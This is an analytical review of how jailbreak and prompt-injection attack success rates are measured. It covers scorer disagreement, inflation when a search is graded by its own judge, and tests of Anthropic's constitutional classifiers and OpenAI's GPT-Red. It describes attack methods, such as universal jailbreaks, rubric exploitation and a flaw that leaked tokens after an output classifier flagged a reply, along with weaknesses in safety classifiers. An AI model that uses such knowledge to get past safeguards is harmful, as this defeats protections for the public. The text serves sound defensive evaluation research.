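The HarmBench classifier counted attacks on Llama-2 as successful more than twice as often as attacks on Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation counted them as successful less than half as often. The human labels show 22 successes against 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66), and the other six scorers put the models within a point of each other.

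The HarmBench classifier's errors on Llama-2 almost cancelled out, so its total was nearly right. On Llama-3, it missed 16 successful attacks and had no false alarms to offset them. OpenAI Moderation found about the same number of real successes on both models but raised three times as many false alarms on Llama-3. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between models in OpenAI Moderation's scores remained statistically significant (p = 0.03). The strongest evidence of a difference thus came from the scorer that agreed least with the human labels. A significance test accounts for chance variation in the models' replies, but it can't correct for a scorer that counts one model's refusals as successful attacks.

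Larger differences appeared with every scorer. Refusal-direction ablation outperformed GCG under all eight, by 58 to 91 points. However, nobody labelled the ablation replies by hand, so it is unknown which margin is most accurate.

### Criteria, errors and cutoffs

Some of the disagreement between scorers comes from different definitions of harm. In response to one request for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated it as parody. Neither pair was plainly wrong, given the criteria it applied.

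The study separates whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could cause harm, though a criterion can combine the two. Refusal matching addresses only the first question, and does so crudely. Its 37 phrases include "never" and "is not", so a detailed answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal if it contains either. Llama Guard 3 classifies the text as safe or unsafe. Wan's rule gives more weight to compliance when the request is severe and more weight to consequences when it is milder. None of the eight scorers matches this rule exactly.

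Flagging a refusal because it mentions bombs is an error under anyone's definition of a successful attack. Developers can fix such errors without settling what harm means, for example by letting the scorer see the request as well as the reply.

The cutoff for counting a score as a success can change the attack success rate even when the scores stay the same. The 1–5 judge gives a rate of 4.6% if scores of 3 or more count as successes. Some papers count only the maximum score, which would lower the rate to 1.3% and kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. The 0–10 judge is much less sensitive to the cutoff, with rates between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most of its scores are near 0 or 10. A paper that reports its judge prompt but not its cutoff therefore omits a choice that can change the rate more than threefold.

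### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out general conditions for comparing attack success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers must specify which requests attackers make, what resources the attackers have and what counts as success. On this account, a comparison is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate accurately measures its own probability ("measurement validity").

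A comparison between two attacks on Llama 2 fails on coherence because its two success rates measure different things. The researchers reported rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG. They generated 392 replies to each request for their own attack and used another model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one reply per request for GCG. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Even a perfect scorer would not have made the two rates comparable.

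The attack set can undermine validity when some prompts filed under a prohibited category don't request anything prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another team had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. One prompt under adult content is a request for tips on using dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts under political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. The other team had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a failure of the models' safeguards.

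Scorers undermine validity when their error rates differ between the things compared. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the scorer counts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts, then on average

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a).

In their worked example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for one system, and t is 0.90 and f is 0.30 for the other:

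0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

When attacks rarely succeed, f affects the measured success rate far more than t does because f applies to nearly every reply. For OpenAI Moderation, f was 2.2% on Llama-2 and 6.9% on Llama-3. That difference is enough to explain why OpenAI Moderation rated Llama-3 as weaker, even though it caught a smaller share of the successful attacks on Llama-3 than on Llama-2.

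In principle, a researcher can correct for known error rates by rearranging the formula:

a = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

The correction works only if the researcher measures the error rates separately for each model. Pooled over both models, OpenAI Moderation's t is 27.1% and its f is 4.5%. Correcting with those figures gives success rates of about −5% for Llama-2, which is impossible, and 14% for Llama-3, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% from the human labels. The correction would therefore make the comparison between the models worse.

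Chouldechova and colleagues call the two conditions sufficient, so a comparison that fails them may still reach the right conclusion. This answers the objection that few published comparisons could meet both conditions and that researchers still have to choose between models and defences. Scoring alone could easily produce a gap of four points under one scorer, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 58 points or more that appears under eight different scorers. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red teaming that aims only to find examples of failure, since a single confirmed example is useful whatever the success rate.

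### Results on newer models

The models in the eight-scorer experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and the GCG runs used less computing power than the original attack, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. Results still depend on the scorer, however.

Zhang collected replies from six newer models to HarmBench's 400 requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score them with 12 different judge prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, but DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies still ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing only a prompt's wording, while keeping its structure and framing, changed the rate by up to 20.1 points. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer with another (15.0% against 16.8%).

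Most of this variation came from copyright requests, where the rate changed by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points. Removing the 100 copyright requests, as one of the interviewed researchers did, would probably make the scores far more stable, but only because it drops the subject on which definitions of harm differ most. Zhang had no human labels, so the results can't show which wording was most accurate.

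*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a medical study, found the kind of uneven scoring that the formula describes. GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same 3,534 replies to clinical questions and disagreed on 1,162. GPT-5.4-nano labeled the reply unsafe in all but 15 of those cases. The gap between the two scorers' unsafe rates was 54 points for replies from Gemini 3.5 Flash but less than 5 for those from Grok 4.3. An added safety instruction reduced the rate of unsafe replies by 24.7 points according to one scorer and 13.1 according to the other.

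### Human labels have criteria too

The misses and false alarms in the eight-scorer experiment are all relative to Wan's labels. Nobody else labelled the replies, so agreement between annotators couldn't be measured. Wan also couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false, and reports that an annotator may accept an invented claim as plausible in such cases. With only 48 successes, labelling a few replies differently would noticeably change the results for the better scorers. It would do little to improve the results for OpenAI Moderation, whose false alarms include dozens of refusals.

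Changing the rule for what counts as harmful could matter more than changing the annotator. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which draws on 6,642 human labels, annotators counted a reply as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the information was wrong or the instructions would fail. Under that rule, some of the joking fake news that Wan rejected might count as successful attacks, and OpenAI Moderation's missing category could account for more than 23 misses. However, the annotators saw only replies that another scorer, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, so their labels exclude any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

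The same team can even produce both a scorer and the human labels used to check it, so its idea of a successful jailbreak could shape both. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on two human-labelled datasets, each from the developers of one of those scorers. The results show little sign that this favoured a team's own scorer. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, was the most accurate on both datasets, leading the runner-up by 2.8 points on its own team's dataset and by 2.2 points on the other. JailMeter, the second team's scorer, was not among the top three on its own team's dataset.

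## Attack searches graded by the model that guided them

The scorers in the previous section graded the replies after the attack had finished. In automated red teaming, the scorer's grades often guide the attack as well. A generator, usually a language model, uses each grade to choose its next prompt, until the scorer accepts a reply or the budget runs out. If the same scorer also produces the published success rate, the search keeps replies that the scorer wrongly accepts, and the rate counts them as successes.

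The arrangement is still in use. *Red-TTT* (2026), for example, guides its search mainly with the HarmBench classifier's confidence that an attack has worked, and also bases its final success rate on HarmBench.

### How selection magnifies a small error

A scorer that wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies does little damage when it grades one reply per request. A search gives it many more chances to be wrong. If f is the share of harmless replies that it accepts, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is

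1 − (1 − f)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with f at 1% and 50 attempts per request, the scorer would count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks even if every reply were harmless.

Suppose a tester has 100 requests and the target can be made to comply with 20 of them. Each attempt on those 20 has a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply. The scorer flags every harmful reply and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

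| Attempts per request | Requests with a harmful reply | Requests counted as successes | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 point |
| 10 | 13 | 21 | 8 points |
| 50 | 20 | 52 | 32 points |

The scorer is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, nearly all the extra successes come from the 80 requests the target never answered harmfully.

This example assumes that the search ignores the grades. A search that learns from them will also tend to repeat whatever fools the scorer. If that raised f from 1% to 3%, the scorer would count about 83 of the 100 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, an error that a search could exploit. Errors can also cluster on a few requests, which would make the count grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

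Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of selection without any steering. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each, and counted a request as a success if any reply passed. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% under all three scorers. With 100, it was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a Qwen3 model that followed published scoring instructions. An informal manual review found a rate of about 42%. Repeating the requests did produce harmful replies, but the refusal-phrase search overstated the success rate by about 58 points compared with the manual review, partly because it accepted incoherent text.

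### REPRO's 100% success rate

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, report a 100% attack success rate on all 36 target models. Qwen3-8B graded the replies during the search, and its grades also determined the published rate. Each search stopped as soon as Qwen3-8B accepted a reply, so a reply it wrongly accepted counted as a success and nobody rechecked it. Where the researchers kept query logs, the median request took 24 queries and the longest took 5,589. By the formula above, a grader that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies would produce a false success on 21% of requests within 24 queries.

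The researchers discuss this problem at length and call their headline figures judge-specific. In the first of two checks, they regraded the successful attacks on JailbreakBench and HarmBench using each benchmark's published evaluation prompt. The success rate was 100% on both benchmarks. They don't name the model that ran these prompts, but they write that all their results use a single Qwen3-8B judge, so it was probably the same model with new instructions.

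JailbreakBench's reference scorer is Llama-3-70B and HarmBench's is a trained classifier, so neither benchmark uses Qwen3-8B. An evaluation prompt defines success, but the model still has to apply the definition. If Qwen3-8B mistakes a vague answer for working instructions, it may do so under all three prompts. A trained classifier's judgments also depend on what it learned from its training examples, which a prompt can't reproduce. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own Qwen3 scorer, since accuracy checks on the original scorer don't carry over when a different model follows its instructions.

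The choice of reference scorer may affect measured success rates considerably. Another attack's developers reported 100% success on AdvBench with GPT-4 as judge, but the same attack scored 78% to 93% on JailbreakBench with Llama-3-70B as judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the drop to a stricter judge, though the requests also differed.

For their second check, Alotaibi and Ahmed did change the model, having GPT-4 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model grade 365 saved replies with the same instructions as Qwen3-8B. They conclude that Qwen3-8B was the strictest of the three, so a different judge would have raised their success rates. But their published counts show that it was the most lenient. Qwen3-8B accepted 54 replies that GPT-4 rejected, and rejected only 6 that GPT-4 accepted. The totals support this reading. Qwen3-8B accepted 237 replies, Mistral 223 and GPT-4 189, and each judge's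 total is the same in both comparisons that involve it. If the columns were the other way round, as the paper's text implies, Qwen3-8B would have accepted 189 replies in one comparison and 223 in the other.

GPT-4 thus rejected 23% of the replies that Qwen3-8B accepted, so the comparison no longer supports the claim that Qwen3-8B was too strict to inflate the result. The true success rate isn't necessarily 77%, because the sample covers only five of the 36 targets, GPT-4 makes mistakes too, and a search that had continued past a false success might have found a real one.

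### Judges related to the model that wrote the text

A final scorer can be a different model from the generator and still be closely related to it. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), Qwen3-8B rewrites the prompts, screens out refusals and is also one of the targets. The main judge, gpt-oss-120B, is also a target, as is a smaller model from the same family. The paper argues that comparisons between attacks are consistent because every attack faces the same judge, but they may still be unfair if only some attacks used that judge's grades to improve.

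*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on related judges. The experiments measured which of two ordinary answers a judge prefers, not whether an attack succeeded, so their percentages can't be subtracted from an attack success rate.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a smaller "student" model was then fine-tuned on each set of answers, and the three large models judged the students against each other on two public sets of questions. Because the judges saw identical answers, any difference between two judges' verdicts on the same student had to come from the judges.

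The bias score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds the average of its win rates under both judges. If the student wins 60% under the related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The researchers average this score over the two students in a pair. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B students trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, or from models descended from them.

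| Relationship between judge and data generator | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two generators and judges (−0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students). Style explains part of the bias. In a later run, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text would not reveal the bias.

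One variant is closer to an attack search, because the large models supplied preferences between pairs of answers instead of writing answers for the students to imitate. The bias score in that variant was 5.2%. An attack search repeats this kind of feedback many times, and the experiment does not show whether the bias would build up. Still, the results are a good reason to choose a final scorer from a different model family and to check whether its developers trained it on the search scorer's output.

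### Successes graded again

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained an attacking model on grades from StrongREJECT, then graded its attacks with both StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier. They compared the trained model with the untrained version on 40 requests kept out of training. Against a Llama 3 model with a defence called Circuit Breakers, training raised the success rate from 25% to 72% when graded with StrongREJECT, but only from 50% to 60% when graded with HarmBench.

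Across eight targets, the average gain was 33 points under StrongREJECT, which had guided the training, and 10 under HarmBench. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because the untrained attack already scored at least 88% under HarmBench on three undefended models. On the five defended targets, the average gains were 34 points under StrongREJECT and 13 under HarmBench. The gain is more informative here than the final success rate, which shows little sign of inflation. HarmBench is the more lenient scorer, and its success rates for the trained attack were at least as high as StrongREJECT's on six of the eight targets.

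One of the researchers also labelled replies without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. For the untrained attack on the Circuit Breakers model, the researcher labelled all 65 replies that StrongREJECT had accepted, and the success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%. This attack had not been trained on StrongREJECT's grades, so the extra 25 points came from selecting accepted replies from 128 attempts per request.

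A second automated scorer may make the same mistakes as the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested several judges on human-labelled replies that StrongREJECT had accepted. Each of the three judges with complete figures was right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the other judges tested were wrong, compared with 51% to 59% overall. The study also compared GCG with a variant that uses a judge's grades to guide its search. On replies from Llama 3.1, the judge JailJudge had an AUC of 0.64 for ordinary GCG and 0.48 for the judge-guided variant, which is no better than guessing.

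*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used 600 human-labelled attempts to check both the replies its automated scoring rejected and those it accepted. The scoring wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, including a third of those in biology. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also found that automated grading undercounted successes. On 618 replies, chosen largely because automated grading had been uncertain, a person counted 494 successes and the grader counted 402.

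Scorers like these would understate the success rate when grading one attempt per request, but could overstate it after a long search. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 2.3% would produce at least one false success on 69% of harmless requests after 50 attempts. A missed success matters less in a search because the attacker can try again.

### Separating the search scorer from the final scorer

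The remedy is to use one scorer for the search and another for the final grade, and to have people check a sample of the results.

1. Choose a final scorer from a different developer, with different training data where possible. A new prompt for the same model is not enough.
2. Fix the number of attempts in advance and save every reply. If the search stops at the first accepted reply, a false success can hide a real weakness that later attempts would have found.
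3. Keep the final scorer's grades out of the search, and away from developers who are still adjusting the attack.
4. Draw a random sample from the replies that the final scorer accepted and another from those it rejected. Ask people to label both without seeing the scorer's verdict or the name of the attack.
5. Publish the success rates from both scorers, the human labels and the corrected rate.

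*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, follows part of this procedure. It used one judge to build the dataset and another to grade the final results. Human reviewers checked equal numbers of successes and failures from each judge, and agreed with the first on 94% of its sample and the second on 98%. Every error they found was a false success.

Equal-sized samples from groups of different sizes need to be weighted by group size before calculating an overall rate. For example, if the final scorer accepted 100 of 1,000 replies and people labeled 50 from each group, they might find 40 harmful replies among the accepted ones and one among the rejected. Scaling each count to its full group gives an estimated 80 + 18 = 98 harmful replies, although the 18 is very uncertain because it rests on one harmful reply.

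This gives a rate per reply, while most attack papers report the share of requests with at least one success. Limbach and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of a request's K accepted replies is harmful as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the share of accepted replies that people confirm as harmful. With p at 20%, one accepted reply gives a 20% chance and ten give 89%. However, ten near-identical replies may all have been wrongly accepted for the same reason, so people should label several replies to the same request before relying on the higher figure.

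For some attacks, a program can check the outcome directly. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a testing platform that feeds hints from each round's result into the next attempt. They plant invented secrets in the target, so a program can compare a supposed leak with the planted text. An attack doesn't count as a success if the target only makes up a convincing password. The method works only for attacks with a known right answer.

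## Classifiers and models tested on their developer's own generated attacks

An AI company can have its own models write thousands of attacks, train a defence on some of them and test it on others. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and both also test their defences on attacks by people outside the company. The gap between the two scores does not isolate how much testing on generated attacks inflates the defence's score, because the human tests also differed in effort, incentives and what counted as success.

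### From a written list to training prompts

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two detectors that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving out information about weapons of mass destruction. The process starts from a "constitution", a plain-language taxonomy of permitted and forbidden content. The published example, on chemical weapons, forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most strictly controlled chemicals. Its permitted list includes school chemistry and gardening advice, but also crimes such as phishing, because this detector covers only chemical weapons.

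The constitution becomes training data in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, writes requests that span both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to them, and another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. An automated pipeline varies the texts by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
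4. Anthropic fine-tunes two classifiers on the results, along with harmless texts from outside contractors. One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads the reply as the model writes it, and can stop it partway.

Adding the texts generated from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a detector that can tell harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry can use a lower threshold without raising more false alarms.

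### What the synthetic test shared with the training data

For the test, Sharma and colleagues chose ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with jailbreak techniques from published work, internal red teaming and automated text changes. They kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They had also used some of the text changes to generate training data, so they built a held-out subset of 5,681 prompts that used only techniques absent from the training pipeline.

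| Part of the test | Overlap with the detector's development |
|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | Chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution |
| Jailbreak techniques | Partly the same, but all absent from training in the held-out subset |
| Scorer | The model that wrote the marking rubrics received a version of the constitution's lists |
| Thresholds | Chosen to catch as many of the test attacks as possible, within limits on false alarms |

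The attack set, the detector and the scorer all depend on one definition of harm. This is reasonable for a detector meant to enforce that definition, but the test can't reveal a dangerous topic that the constitution omits. Choosing the thresholds probably inflated the score only slightly, since the team set just two numbers using thousands of prompts.

The held-out subset tests the input classifier much better than the output classifier, because it holds out input techniques but not necessarily anything that the output classifier reads. The output classifier did better on this subset than on the familiar techniques. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. A new technique changes the prompt, but the reply may look much like those in the training data. The new techniques also tended to make the model's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious.

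### The synthetic score beside replayed human prompts

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports a test of 10,000 prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The paper describes the attempts as held out, but the held-out subset is much smaller than 10,000, so the headline figure probably includes some techniques from the training pipeline.

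Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the prompts that people had written in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

The gap between 4.4% and 0.5% does not show that the synthetic attacks were harder, because the two sets differ too much. The team had removed synthetic prompts that failed against a helpful-only model, whereas the human set included people's failed attempts. Even a helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the human prompts, probably because people had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. A synthetic attack also counted as a success if the answer covered about a quarter of the topics in a typical unprotected answer, compared with half for a human prompt.

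The classifiers cut successful attacks by a similar proportion on both sets, 95% on the synthetic set and 96% on the human set. These results don't suggest inflation, but they are only weak evidence against it because the two tests used different classifiers. The prototype tested on the human prompts refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, while the version in the synthetic test raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

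### The bug bounty and the public challenge

The goal of both human tests was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every question on a list. Such a strategy would be most useful to someone without expertise, who would need help with many steps.

| | Synthetic test | Bug bounty | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
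| Questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Attackers | Automated pipeline | 183 active participants | 339 participants |
| Effort | 10,000 prompts | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats |
| Top advertised prize | – | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | None | One, plus one borderline case |

Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants to the bounty and described the defence's design to them. A language model marked each answer against a rubric, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the average for a helpful-only model's answers. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Participants spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours in total (90% interval), which may be too high because the estimate relies partly on their own reports.

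None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when answers needed half the detail of a helpful-only answer, but none answered more than five when they needed the full detail. The best reports mostly exploited the marking rubric rather than weaknesses in the classifiers, so the half-detail figures probably overstate how much useful information people obtained.

In the public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. HackerOne, which helped run the event, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two used several separate jailbreaks. An automated scorer gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all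 week. A corrected scorer would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

### Source, effort and the success criterion

In the synthetic test, no single technique got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks. People then found a universal jailbreak within a week. The larger number of attempts could explain this by itself, even if the participants' independence from Anthropic's generator made no difference. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 300,000 chats, 10,000 attempts would produce 0.03 on average. The participants could also learn from each failure, whereas the synthetic prompts were fixed.

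Outsiders did the attacking in both the bounty and the challenge, so independence can't explain their different outcomes either. The estimated hours were also similar. But the bounty's classifiers were extremely strict, its list had two more questions, and its participants got slower feedback, and any of these could account for the difference.

The success criterion makes an even larger difference. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Such partial successes were common. In the bounty, the hardest question had four successful reports at the half-detail standard and the easiest had over 30. In the challenge, all 339 participants passed the first question, four passed the last, and one had a universal jailbreak. The success rate for the same week of attacks is 100%, 1.2% or 0.3%, depending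 on the criterion. The 100% may mean only that Anthropic counted people as participants once they had passed the first question.

The kinds of problem independent attackers found show their value more clearly. One bounty report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but an implementation error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. The synthetic test mainly scored complete replies, so it could easily have missed a delay in stopping a flagged one.

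### What changed in the successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further adversarial testing exposed a weakness in the original design. One classifier saw only the input and the other only the output, so neither could judge a reply in light of the request. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together, which was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

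Later versions reduced the extra compute by adding a lightweight first stage. In the final system, a linear probe on the protected model's activations checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial.

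The team still trained the classifiers on synthetic data generated from a constitution, but used human red teaming to compare the systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight at that standard.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the programme |
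|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The rate fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the first, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of revealing one or none.

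Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks easier to find. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting high-risk attacks that weren't universal.

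Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Neither group drew its attacks from Anthropic's generator, so the difference must come from skill, tools, time or incentives. One group of outsiders finding nothing is therefore weak evidence of what a better-equipped group would find.

Cunningham and colleagues also built a fixed test set of about 7,000 human red-team exchanges, all from people whose exchanges had never been used to train the classifiers. Holding out people is stricter than holding out individual prompts, because one person's prompts are likely to resemble each other. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the best probe.

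Even this figure is not fully independent of development, because the team compared probe designs on the same 7,000 exchanges. When they combined two detectors, they also chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on this set. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe combined with the larger classifier, so tuning the weights can't have inflated that result much, but the effect of choosing among probe designs is unknown.

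Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting. Neither paper measures how large that effect is. Measuring it would require testing one detector, at a fixed threshold, on both generated and human-written attacks with the same scoring rules.

### GPT-Red's machine-written and human test sets

OpenAI's July 2026 paper *GPT-Red* comes closer to such a comparison because it reports results for one model, GPT-5.6, on both kinds of attack. OpenAI used attacks written by GPT-Red, its attacking model, to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection. The table covers injections hidden in outside content.

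| Test | Who wrote the attacks | What OpenAI kept out of GPT-5.6's training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sets | GPT-Red | The stronger half of a set of attacks, one dataset from each domain, and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Automated exercise | GPT-Red, with feedback from the target | The whole exercise, which mirrors a 2025 public competition | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
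| Replayed competition attacks | People | The competition's attacks | Resisted 100%, after correction of one scoring error |

GPT-5.6 scores 11 to almost 50 points higher on the human attacks than on GPT-Red's held-out attacks. If the shared generator had inflated the score, GPT-5.6 should have scored higher on GPT-Red's attacks. But OpenAI deliberately put GPT-Red's strongest attacks in the test and trained on the weaker ones. For the human attacks, it replayed prompts that people in the competition had used against earlier models.

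GPT-Red's own results show why replaying old attacks is a weak test. OpenAI had an early version of GPT-Red attack nine defending models, then tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks were often specific to their target and did not always work on other models. A perfect score on old human attacks therefore doesn't mean that people would fail against GPT-5.6 if they could experiment on it.

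The automated exercise is a narrower comparison because it uses the competition's scenarios. GPT-Red is again the more successful attacker there, by under 4 points. Part of this gap reflects its ability to query the target and revise its attacks. To isolate the effect of the attacks' source, people would need to attack GPT-5.6 directly, with the same access and number of attempts. GPT-Red had a higher success rate than the human competitors against the older GPT-5.1, but OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

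To test injections that users type directly into a chat, OpenAI used five machine-written sets of attacks and one human-written set, TensorTrust, which comes from an online game. One machine-written set came from an attacker that specialised in a single kind of deception. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red uses the same kind of deception, so GPT-5.6 was probably trained on many similar attacks. The gain shows that training worked against a known kind of attack, but it doesn't measure improvement against prompt injection in general. GPT-5.6 also improved on TensorTrust, but OpenAI's discussion doesn't state by how much, so the two gains can't be compared.

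The variety of the generated attacks also depends on how OpenAI trained the attacker. In early experiments with a single defending model, attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders produced more variety. A defence trained and tested on the narrower set could look strong after learning to resist only a few kinds of attack.

### Describing the test to the data generator

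A developer can also fit training data to a test without using any of the test's items, by telling the generator what the test contains. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured the effect of such a description. He trained probes on conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. These tasks involve monitoring rather than attack detection, but several of the detectors above use similar probes.

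Four language models each wrote 600 training conversations per task under two conditions. The general prompt gave only a definition of the task and one contrasting pair of examples, while the detailed prompt added a paragraph describing every kind of conversation in the evaluation. Checkervarty checked that the generated texts contained no copies or near-copies of the evaluation conversations, then tested the probes on those conversations, which came from 14 datasets and numbered 6,462 in total.

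The table gives the average AUC over the four generators for probes trained on 590 conversations. The last column gives the result for the same kind of probe trained on other conversations from the test datasets.

| Task | General prompt | With description of the test | Gain | Trained on the test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.877 | 0.933 | 5.6 points | 0.981 |
| Harmful replies | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.4 points | at least 0.984 |
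| Following instructions | 0.712 | 0.841 | 12.9 points | 0.980 |

The benefit of the description also varied by generator. It ranged from 3 points to almost 18 for instruction following, but for harmful replies the description lowered one generator's result by 3.4 points. Generating more conversations without the description did not reliably make up for its absence. With one generator, the instruction probe's AUC peaked at 0.778 with 80 conversations and fell to 0.712 with 590.

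These gains are a real improvement if an operator describes the traffic that the detector will face. But if a developer describes a benchmark that differs from real traffic, the score may be inflated, and some or all of the gain may disappear in use.

Even with the general prompt, Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by using separate conversations from the same sources as the test. This may have raised the scores in both conditions, and the study doesn't show how well a developer without access to those sources would have done.

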